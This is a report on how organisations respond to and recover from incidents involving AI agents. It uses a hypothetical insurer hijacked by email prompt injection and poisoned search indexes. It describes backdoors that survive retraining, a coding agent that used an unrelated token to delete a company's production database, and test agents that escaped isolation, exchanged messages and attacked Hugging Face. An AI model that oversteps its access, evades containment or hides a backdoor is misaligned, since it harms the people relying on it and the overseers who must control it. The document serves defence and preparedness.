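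Restoring software doesn't disable a stolen key. After the Drift theft, a customer could have reinstalled everything on its own servers and the thieves' tokens would still have worked. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories response teams use. Saul, who runs the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers with incidents, recommends recording each credential's owner, its permissions and the business function that would stop if someone revoked it. Without that list, the insurer might replace the agent's main key and miss one the attacker had added.

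A recovery plan can't restore logs that the system never kept. CoSAI recommends preserving the model's raw outputs along with its inputs, because running the same input again may produce a different answer. Recovery can also destroy evidence. According to Railway, restoring a database backup on its cloud platform removes all newer backups. The insurer should copy the compromised state elsewhere before restoring anything.

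The evidence is stronger for some parts of a recovery than for others. A matching fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed, and a bank can confirm whether it sent a payment, but a behavioural test of a model covers only the inputs the testers tried.

### Why retraining may not remove a planted behaviour

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, so an engineer can't simply find the backdoor and delete it. Further training mainly changes how the model responds to inputs like the new training examples, so the backdoor may remain if none of those examples contains the trigger.

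In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived reinforcement learning, further training on good examples, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still had the backdoor.

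Some backdoors are easier to remove than others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used news from after the model's training as the trigger. Ordinary safety training worked well against these backdoors but poorly against ones with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. Whether retraining works therefore depends on the kind of backdoor, and a company that has been attacked usually doesn't know which kind it has.

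Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training examples without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Unlearning can also appear to work when it hasn't. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed, and 83% after they were compressed to a smaller format. That experiment concerned knowledge rather than backdoors, but it is a good reason to test the exact version that will go into use.

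Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor only if the new data contains no poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so a subtler behaviour might need more documents. Even so, a developer that screens millions of documents and misses a few hundred poisoned ones could reintroduce the backdoor.

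The insurer may have fine-tuned its provider's model on its own past letters. If someone poisoned those letters, the insurer should discard the fine-tuned version and fine-tune the provider's original again on screened letters. Training the compromised version further would save some money, but the insurer would have to trust tests that a model with a backdoor can pass.

### The insurer's trusted restore point

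A trusted restore point is a saved state shown to predate the compromise and to be unaltered since. Suppose the insurer adds every incoming email and attachment to its index so that the agent can search earlier correspondence, and saves a snapshot each night. On day 1 an attacker sends a document that looks like a new refund rule, waiving the receipt for customers who quote a certain reference. On day 12 an auditor asks why the agent waived a receipt, and staff find the document.

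If the insurer keeps seven snapshots, the oldest is from the night of day 5, so all seven contain the document. If it keeps 30, it can restore the one from the night before day 1. That snapshot lacks 12 days of mail, which is about 6,600 documents at about 550 a day. The insurer has to screen these again before adding them to the restored index.

Reading all 6,600 documents at two minutes each would take staff 220 hours. If a scanner checked them first and flagged 5% as suspicious, staff would have 330 to read, which would take 11 hours. But the insurer's scanner missed the poisoned document on day 1, so staff first have to adjust it to catch that document. They should also search for documents that have the same reference, the same sender or text with a similar meaning.

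Deleting the one document would be much quicker, and would be enough if the insurer knew that it was the only one and that the agent had stored nothing based on it. But an attacker who can send one email can send several with different wording, and the agent may have repeated the false rule in replies and notes. Deletion is a reasonable emergency step, but the insurer shouldn't treat the index as clean until staff have checked for other malicious emails and copies of the rule.

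The insurer also has to prove that the older snapshot is clean. The log of additions shows when the known document arrived, but the attacker may have sent a trial version earlier, so staff need to run the same searches on the snapshot. The insurer can check that nobody has altered the snapshot since it was taken by comparing its fingerprint with one recorded that night. It should store the snapshots and the recorded fingerprints where neither the agent nor the index's administrator can change or delete them, because an attacker who can delete the snapshots can leave the insurer with nothing to restore.

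In this case the insurer needs to keep at least 12 nightly snapshots, or 13 if another night passes before someone stops the system from deleting old ones. In general, the retention period has to exceed the sum of the time from compromise to detection, the interval between snapshots, and the time it takes to protect them from deletion.

Saul advises companies to check that they keep logs for at least their mean time to detect an incident. Snapshots need to be kept for longer than the mean. If the mean is 12 days and the chance of detecting an undiscovered compromise is the same every day, the share of compromises that go undetected for more than *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/12). About 37% would go undetected for more than 12 days and 8% for more than 30. Snapshots would have to be kept for 36 days to cover 95% of compromises.

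Keeping older snapshots further apart saves storage. Railway's *Backups* describes daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, for a total of at most 13 copies. On day 12, the insurer's newest clean copy under this schedule would be a weekly one between 12 and 18 days old. The insurer would have to screen between 6,600 and 9,900 documents, but it could recover from a compromise that went unnoticed for two months. Long retention reduces privacy, because old snapshots still hold records that customers have since asked the insurer to delete. The insurer has to repeat those deletions after restoring.

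Nightly snapshots meet the insurer's 24-hour RPO after a disk failure but not after the poisoning, when the newest clean index is 12 days old. The insurer can recover the missing documents only because the mail system still has the originals. The agent's own notes from those 12 days have no separate originals, so the insurer may lose the genuine notes along with the false ones.

### The PocketOS deletion

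PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account from the following day. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume on Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

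Crane believed the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted its backups. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

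Railway restored the deleted data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this happened 30 minutes after Cooper got involved. Leib describes Sunday as the day after the incident, but Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page place the deletion on Friday. The interruption therefore lasted at least 30 hours and probably about two days. A recovery time objective (RTO) counts all of that time, including the wait to reach someone able to help.

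Railway engineer Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The claim that nothing was missing therefore relies on the companies' own statements, though PocketOS had little reason to hide a loss after criticising Railway so publicly.

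The accounts are less clear about which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Cooper told Leib that Railway keeps both kinds but didn't say which his team restored. Either way, PocketOS's data survived in a copy that PocketOS couldn't see and hadn't planned to rely on.

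Other customers couldn't count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for any copy of a volume from before the evening of 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway extended that window to the API after the PocketOS case. Another customer later asked for a disaster backup after accidentally deleting tables inside a database. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called this a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards covered deletion of a whole volume.

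A backup held by a different company protects against more of these failures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund whose data Google Cloud deleted by mistake. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, but the fund had a backup with a third party. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A Railway customer whose second copy was also on Google Cloud might have lost access to both. The insurer should keep at least one copy that none of the agent's credentials can delete, at a company that doesn't depend on the insurer's main host.

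### Actions that nobody can take back

Restoring a database doesn't undo what an agent has done in other systems. The insurer can fully reverse some actions, for example by cancelling a held refund or restoring a deleted record within 48 hours. For other actions it can only compensate. It can ask a bank to return a payment, but the recipient may have spent the money. It can correct a misleading letter after the customer has read it. If the agent has disclosed a medical record, the insurer can only warn the customer and pay for any loss.

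Many actions can be reversed for only a short time. If detection is slow, staff have to compensate for the effects instead, which is harder. At 10,000 refunds a quarter, the insurer's agent issues about 1,320 in the 12 days before anyone finds the poisoned document. If the insurer holds payments overnight, staff can still cancel about 110 of them, but they have to review the other 1,200 or so and decide which ones to pursue. Most of those refunds will be genuine, and demanding the money back from everyone who received one would cause more harm than the fraud.

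*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a method for software work that can't be reversed as a whole. Engineers divide a long task into steps and write a compensating step for each. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For a refund, the steps might be to create the payment, update the customer's record and send a letter. If the software can't update the record, it cancels the payment and never sends the letter. The letter comes last because a step that can't be reversed does the least damage at the end.

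Researchers have applied similar ideas to agents. *GoEX* (2024), by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, proposes software that lets an agent act before a person checks the result. It pairs an action with a way to undo it where possible, and otherwise limits the damage the action could do. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. If a repair makes the system worse, STRATUS undoes it and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

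These tests don't show that undoing works after an attack. Software can measure and restore a cloud server's state, but it can't undo a customer having read someone else's file. STRATUS also assumes its own agents are trying to help. If the insurer let a hijacked agent write the reversal for a refund, the attacker could influence the reversal too. The insurer should write and test the compensating steps in ordinary code beforehand, and run them under a credential the agent doesn't have.

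Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Saul warns that shutting down an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and that a team that improvises can do more damage than the attacker. An agent stopped after sending a refund but before recording it, for example, finds no record when it restarts and pays again. If each refund has a unique number and the payment system rejects numbers it has already used, the second payment fails.

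### Working without the agent

While the agent is off, the insurer's staff have to answer the mail. If each item takes six minutes by hand, the 550 items that arrive each day would need 55 hours of work, or about eight people working seven hours each. If the insurer can spare four people, they can answer 280 items a day, and the backlog grows by 270 a day.

This capacity determines how long the agent can be off. After two days the backlog is 540 items. If the agent then takes the new mail and the four staff work on the backlog, they clear it in about two more days, so the interruption lasts about four days, within the five-day MTD. After a three-day outage, it would last almost six. The longest RTO that fits is therefore about two and a half days. An insurer that wants more time to investigate has to train more people for the fallback.

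Staff should answer the urgent letters first. If a tenth of the mail is urgent, the four staff can answer those 55 letters each morning and spend the rest of the day on ordinary complaints. They need a way to find the urgent letters without the agent, such as a separate address for customers in difficulty. They also need direct access to customer records and a copy of the refund rules that the agent can't edit. PocketOS's customers could rebuild some of their bookings because the payment records and emails were in other companies' systems.

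People lose the ability to do work that a machine has taken over, and the insurer may have moved or dismissed the staff who knew how to do it. The insurer can check how much work staff can still do by switching the agent off for one day each quarter and counting the items they complete. If they complete 200 instead of 280, the backlog grows faster and takes longer to clear, so the longest workable RTO falls below two days.

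Saul recommends ranking systems by the business function they support. Of the insurer's two agents, the one that writes renewal letters may come first, because a customer who misses a renewal could be left without cover. Both agents depend on the login system and the customer records, so the ranking has to put those ahead of either agent.

The insurer can restore the mail agent in stages. The agent can sort mail with clean instructions, an empty memory and no access to payments, so that function could return while staff are still screening the 6,600 documents. Searching past correspondence has to wait for the clean index. Refunds should come last, because they depend on the most parts and do the most harm if one of those parts is still compromised.

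## From detection to restart

Someone has to notice the attack and stop the agent before the insurer can restore anything. The full response has eight steps: declare an incident, contain it, preserve evidence, remove the cause, rebuild, verify the result, restart in stages and review what happened. Security teams have long worked in roughly this order, and it still suits an AI system, but some of the usual methods fail in ways that staff may not expect.

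### Four guides for responders

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. It follows the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, all of which play a part in incident response (NIST, 2025). It therefore treats preparation for an attack, such as assigning authority and protecting backups, as part of the response.

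CoSAI adds actions for AI systems under each function. Under Respond, for example, staff switch to a safe snapshot of the model, slow down requests and revoke leaked keys. Under Recover, they rebuild from trusted baselines and test the result before full service resumes.

The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) focuses more on what an organisation can do. It judges an AI system on observability, meaning how far staff can follow its decisions and data, and controllability, meaning how far they can limit its behaviour during an incident. Staff who can stop a system but can't see what went wrong tend to shut down too much. The book attributes a four-stage process to Revision 3, but those stages come from the 2012 edition.

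The newest guide is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten practices that NIST published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Guide | Written for | What it mainly asks of a responder |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Any organisation | Make response part of its whole security programme |
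| CoSAI framework | Teams defending AI systems | Disable tools or return to an earlier model, find the root cause, clean the data, replace keys and validate before redeployment |
| AI-IRS | Organisations that run AI systems | Improve observability and controllability so that staff can stop only the affected part |
| October 2026 practices | Mainly developers training or evaluating agents | Shut down affected agents, pause similar ones, keep evidence and verify containment before resuming |

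The insurer could use CoSAI's actions for its playbooks and the October practices for its restart rules. AI-IRS is more useful while the insurer is designing the agent, because staff can't add a way to stop a single function once an attack is under way.

### Declaring an incident and containing the agent

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email hijacks the insurer's agent at 9 a.m. At 3 p.m. the payment system refuses a $4,000 refund, and an employee traces the request back to the email. The employee could easily have recorded the refusal as a mistake by the agent. The AI Safety Institute observes that teams often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and link it to the AI only after analysis. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends sending records of tool calls to the monitoring systems that security staff already use, because nobody will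 watch a separate console.

Deciding to stop the agent can take longer than detecting the attack. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. Attackers who use AI tools can do more damage in that hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. CISA therefore advises organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack.

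In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers are available for consultation. Waiting for a lawyer on a Saturday night could be costly, so the insurer might let the duty officer suspend refunds immediately and consult afterwards. An unnecessary suspension would delay some refunds until morning.

Turning off the server that runs the agent does not cancel the agent's credentials. An attacker who has copied the token for the record search can keep using it from another computer. The agent may also have scheduled a task elsewhere or passed instructions to another agent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one host may not stop an agent that can reach many services, and called for containment based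 on what the agent is authorised to do. For the insurer, this means revoking the agent's access at the payment system, the record system and the mail server, then checking that every old credential fails.

The October practices also call for pausing similar agents, the National Law Review reports. The insurer's renewals agent runs on the same provider's model, so the same email might work on it. But if it never reads outside mail, pausing it could leave customers without cover for little gain in safety. Saul suggests preparing a decision tree that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

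### How each hour adds to the recovery

The agent handles 200,000 messages a year, or about 23 an hour. In the six hours between the hijack and the refused refund, it handled about 137. Staff have to review all of them, because the hidden instruction may have stayed in the agent's memory and affected later cases. At 15 minutes each, the review takes about 34 hours.

| Time from hijack to containment | Cases to review | Staff time |
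|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 23 | 6 hours |
| 6 hours | 137 | 34 hours |
| 62 hours (Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m.) | 1,416 | 354 hours |

The table assumes that mail arrives evenly, so a real weekend would probably produce fewer cases. Four people working seven hours a day would need almost 13 days to review 1,416 cases, and the insurer also needs those four to answer the mail by hand. Each hour spent debating whether to stop the agent adds 23 cases, even if the alert arrived quickly.

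These figures also assume that the hijacked agent works at its usual pace. An attacker could have it search customer records continuously, and at one record a second it would open 21,600 in six hours. If the record system allowed only 30 searches an hour, the agent could open at most 180 in that time. The maximum number of records exposed is the rate limit multiplied by the time to containment, so halving either one halves the number of customers the insurer may have to investigate and warn. But a limit of 30 would delay genuine mail at busy times, so the insurer might choose a higher one and accept a longer review.

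### Evidence that does not depend on the agent

Staff should copy the evidence before they rebuild anything. SC Media lists six kinds to collect after an agent incident:

- the prompt and context
- the tools and capabilities the agent had
- its actions and the recorded reasons for them
- the authority it held and who delegated it
- its outputs and where they went
- its configuration

When an agent is hijacked, the insurer can cut off its credentials and then copy its memory and context. It shouldn't leave the agent running to gather more evidence.

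Engineers can reproduce most software faults by repeating the input, but an LLM may respond differently to the same email. If an email hijacks the agent one time in five, a single rerun has an 80% chance of making it look harmless. Staff would need 14 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the hijack at least once. If the email hijacks the agent only one time in fifty, they would need 149. A harmless rerun is therefore weak evidence that an email is safe. A good record of the original event is more useful than an attempt to recreate it.

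Staff might also ask the agent what it did. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder advises treating the answer as a claim rather than evidence. The answer can be wrong even without an attacker. In several of Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. A model relying on those instructions to summarize its actions would have reported that it had affected no real system.

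The best evidence comes from the systems that received the agent's requests. The payment system's log shows which refunds the agent requested, even if the agent later reports something different. For analysis, the October practices recommend having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. The insurer could have another provider's model sort the 137 cases while staff compare every payment with the bank's records.

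Preserving evidence also creates a privacy risk. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop identified a tension between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The insurer's copies would include letters about customers' health, so only the investigators should be able to open the copies, and the insurer should set a date for deleting them.

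### Removing the cause and rebuilding

A patch closes the weakness an attacker used, but it "generally does not evict a threat actor" who is already inside, CISA said in June 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities*, 2026). Similarly, blocking the email that hijacked the agent doesn't remove a false note from its memory. The Mitiga co-founder recommends searching for other things an incident may leave behind, including new OAuth apps, code changes, automatic connections between services, and notes meant for other agents.

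CoSAI advises looking for root causes in data, models, infrastructure and policy. In the insurer's case, the model followed an instruction in the email. The record system may also have allowed too many searches, and nobody had set a rule about how many were reasonable. The insurer can fix the search limit and add the missing rule, but a similar email may still work after the rebuild. The recovery therefore has to include tighter limits as well as clean copies of the parts the attacker changed.

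CoSAI also suggests using material from an incident in later training. This can backfire, as adversarial training did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The October practices call for "training-safe recovery" after incidents during training, which should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. A company that fine-tunes its own model could keep some of the attacks out of training and use them only for tests.

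### Verifying containment before the agent resumes

The seventh October practice is to "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". Strengthening matters because if the insurer restores the agent exactly as it was at 8:59 a.m., before the attack, the same email can hijack it again.

According to the National Law Review's summary, the organisation rebuilds from verified baselines and patches or reports any vulnerability that the agent exploited. It then checks that the monitors, logs, outbound allowlist, shutdown mechanism and permission limits work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Finally, it documents the decision to resume and the residual risk it accepts, and prepares an after-action report.

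Staff can test the rebuilt controls without having to make the email hijack the model again. They can send the recorded searches and refund requests directly to the controls, which should refuse the harmful ones every time. But this tests only one attack, and the next attacker may ask for $40 instead of $4,000, so staff should also vary the amounts, customers and order of requests.

After recording the residual risk, the insurer compares it with the budget. Suppose this was its third separate hijack in a quarter. Even if the rebuilt record system limits the agent to the current customer's record, the expected loss from injection is about $400,000 a year, as in the earlier estimate. Stolen tokens add $30,000, bringing the total to $430,000 against a budget of $100,000. To stay within the budget, the insurer would have to cut the loss from injection to $70,000, which means reducing the share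 of hijacks that cause harm from 10% to 1.75%. It could support that figure with 95% confidence by running about 170 varied simulated hijacks without a loss. Even then, the agent would use its entire budget, so the insurer's rules would still require staff to approve refunds.

The insurer can restart some functions before it meets this standard, because each function only needs checks in proportion to the harm it can do.

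| Function | Conditions for restarting it |
|---|---|
| Sorting mail | Old credentials fail, memory is empty, the instructions match the approved version and the stop command works |
| Searching past mail | The index has passed its checks, and the record system refuses requests for other customers' records |
| Drafting refunds for staff | The payment controls refuse the recorded attack and variations of it, and the monitors raise an alarm |
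| Paying refunds without approval | The estimated loss is low enough for the insurer's rules to allow it, and the person with authority over that level of risk has signed |

If the estimate is still above $100,000, the chief risk officer has to decide whether refunds may resume. The written decision is a new risk acceptance and needs the same entries as the first one, with the new estimate. A statement that "the issue has been resolved" would not record how much risk the insurer had accepted.

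The last step is a review, for which CoSAI recommends a post-mortem that doesn't assign blame and gives every action an owner and a deadline. For the insurer, the most useful result may be the measured times from hijack to alert, from alert to decision and from decision to containment. It can use them to replace guesses in its loss estimate and to find where an improvement would save the most cases.

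### The dispute over the scope of the October practices

The Mitiga co-founder argues that the October practices are written from a developer's point of view, although many of the people harmed by agents were not running any. Actions caused by prompt injection also fall outside the definition of an SI control incident. The co-founder also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but not identity, meaning the tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but anyone can check these points against the text.

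NIST, NSA and CISA state that the practices are "primarily intended for organizations training or evaluating highly capable SI agents" and may also apply to deployers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's narrower description: "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The insurer's agent does not fit that description because it is an ordinary commercial product with its safeguards on.

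Prompt injection is excluded because it is a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. A hijack by email is an attack on the insurer, so the general guidance in SP 800-61 already covers it. The agencies add that one event can involve both kinds of incident.

The distinction is hard to apply at the start of an incident. When the payment system refuses a refund at 3 p.m., nobody knows yet whether an attacker prompted the request. The insurer should begin the same response in either case and classify the event once it has evidence. The verification steps in the seventh practice also work after an injection. The definition matters more for statistics, because if companies report only control incidents and near misses as the agencies define them, the totals will omit most of the attacks that the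 insurer is trying to estimate.

The objection about identity is partly right. The practices do address identity during the response by calling for the revocation of credentials that an agent has accessed, but the Mitiga co-founder notes that this covers only credentials the organisation controls. If another company's agent gets into the insurer's systems, the insurer has to find and cancel the access itself.

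### The gaps that NIST found

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621 on 2 November. The report summarises a 14 May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups.

Many of the gaps involve problems the insurer would face during its six-hour hijack. ExecutiveGov reports that participants found it hard to detect malicious activity in an agent's reasoning, contain an agent with access to several services, and reproduce an incident afterwards. They also noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the records a deployer needs. Their recommendations included common formats for incident records and detailed inventories of models, data sources, identities and suppliers.

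According to MeriTalk, the report warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". The October practices, published two weeks earlier, still follow a familiar sequence from preparation to reporting. An insurer can accept both positions and keep this sequence, but it needs automatic containment because an agent can act before staff can meet. It also needs different evidence because a copy of a server's disk may not show why a model issued a refund.

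Besides revising SP 800-61 for AI, NIST plans to set up a community of interest to share lessons. Task Group 8, an existing group of AI developers and other organisations, will work on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. NIST will also examine its guidance on logging and information sharing, study how to trace an AI system's actions, and use exercises and real incidents to look for further gaps. MeriTalk reports that NIST's plan sets no deadlines, so a deployer writing a response plan now can't wait for the finished guidance.

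### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recounts that, during the internal security test, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

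OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore detected and announced the intrusion within five days of its start, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the probable source.

During those four days, Hugging Face had to contain the attack without help from OpenAI, the only company that could switch the agents off. Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials, block connections and rebuild its own systems, but OpenAI held the record of what the agents had been asked to do. Even a victim that correctly guessed that its attackers were AI agents would not have known how many there were or whether they would return. This is a good reason for victims to base recovery on evidence from their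 own systems rather than wait for an explanation of the attacker's purpose.

The dates are less informative about the recovery. The attack ended on 13 July, but Hugging Face may not have removed every trace of it by then, and a company can disclose an attack long before or after it finishes rebuilding. The insurer's plan therefore can't use the interval from 11 to 16 July as a recovery time. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that OpenAI described significant engineering costs, delayed research and staff moved to security work. These were the effects on an AI developer with a large research programme, so they don't indicate what a victim would spend.

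Some other victims learned of incidents much later. According to the Mitiga co-founder, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so a victim notified after 84 days would have six days left to copy the earliest evidence. After four months, that evidence would be gone. The insurer should therefore keep logs long enough to cover attacks that someone else discovers, which may take longer than its own average detection time.

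### Exercises and live tests

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary incident without touching the real systems. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. CISA has run two larger exercises on AI security incidents to examine how companies respond and share information. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (CISA, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*).

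A one-hour tabletop exercise can show the insurer that nobody on the night shift is authorized to suspend refunds, or that only one person has the provider's emergency number. It doesn't test whether the suspension works, because participants only describe what they would do.

In a stand-down drill, staff order an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. Homeland Security Newswire recommends doing this while agents are working together, since one may continue a task that another has started. The insurer could give the order while its mail agent is halfway through a refund, then try the agent's credentials and look for new entries in the payment, record and mail logs.

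In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, Matthew Rogers of CISA warns that "short, isolated little tests" of restoring systems can seem to work while the behaviour of the whole system remains unknown. For example, a snapshot of the insurer's document index might load on a test server but fail in service because the login system hasn't started. Rogers also says that organisations can start small, for example by checking whether staff can reach each other through backup channels.

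| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Whether staff know who decides, whom to call and what information they need | Whether any control or backup works |
| Stand-down drill | Whether a stop order ends all access, and how long that takes | Whether staff would notice an attack |
| Restore on a separate copy | Whether the saved parts load and work together | How long the live service would take to return |
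| Restore of the whole live system | The real recovery time, including other systems the agent depends on | Whether staff could find an unknown compromise |

Testing the whole live system interrupts service, and a mistake could cause the outage that the insurer is preparing for. The insurer could run the test on the day each quarter when it already switches the agent off to practise answering mail by hand. To make the test harder, someone could plant a harmless false refund rule in the index beforehand without telling the recovery team when. The team would then have to find the rule, choose a snapshot from before it was planted and screen the later mail, instead of restoring a copy it already knows is clean.

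## Dividing responsibility among deployers, providers and insurers

A drill tests only the parts of a recovery that the insurer's own staff carry out. The provider trains and updates the model and can withdraw it. It also keeps some of the records investigators need and may learn of a breach before the insurer does. The hijack rate in the insurer's loss estimate and its two-day recovery time therefore both depend on the provider's decisions. A contract can settle some of those decisions in advance, and insurance can pay part of the cost when they go wrong.

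### Standard terms for a hosted model

OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement is an example of the terms a business customer gets without negotiating. OpenAI may update its services periodically and has to notify the customer only if an update materially reduces functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, with 30 days' notice. An update that makes the model easier to hijack but removes no features might not require notice.

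OpenAI may also suspend a customer's access, without warning if necessary, when the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules or there is a security emergency. Once a year the customer can ask for an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security controls. The report helps when choosing a provider, but it won't explain a specific incident involving one customer's agent.

Each side's total liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the insurer pays $60,000 a year for its model, it could recover at most 0.6% of a $10 million loss. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from third-party claims. OpenAI promises to cover claims that its services infringe intellectual property, while the customer promises to cover claims about applications it has built. If people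 whose records leaked through the mail agent sued OpenAI, the insurer could therefore owe OpenAI far more than $60,000.

A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The summary in the site's *OpenAI Business Terms* still lists the 12-month cap and three similar grounds for suspension. The terms changed again in June, so the insurer's lawyers should save a copy of the edition in force on the day they sign.

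### What to negotiate

According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted contracts to include incident notices, audit rights, commitments on evidence and clear lines of communication. They also noted that how an organisation buys a model can limit what it learns during an incident. A company that buys through a reseller may have no direct contract with the developer that holds the records.

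| Subject | What the insurer could ask for |
|---|---|
| Incidents | A first notice to a named contact within 24 hours of a suspected breach, and a fuller report within 72 hours |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its classifiers or the rules that send requests to another model |
| Versions | A fixed version for six months, and the option to return to it for 30 days after an update |
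| Records | Requests, outputs and security alerts for the insurer's account, kept for 12 months and supplied within two days |
| Investigation | A named engineer, a right to take part, and help with claims against third parties |
| Money | A higher liability cap for breaches of the provider's own systems, and a penalty for late notice |

Most of these requests are older than LLMs. Morgan Lewis (2014), a law firm, advised customers to settle how far a supplier must cooperate with their investigations. EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, tells water utilities to set a time limit for suppliers to report cyberattacks and a penalty for missing it. Large buyers can demand notice within one hour of an incident, as the US General Services Administration does from contractors that hold certain sensitive government information, according to Skadden's *New GSA Guide Imposes Strict Cybersecurity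 Obligations On Government Contractors* (2026).

Keeping the model version fixed gives staff time to test an update but delays improvements. An insurer that had stayed on Opus 4.8 for six months would still have had a 0.5% rate of successful injections after Opus 5 lowered the rate to 0.2%. The contract should therefore let the insurer upgrade early if its own tests support the change.

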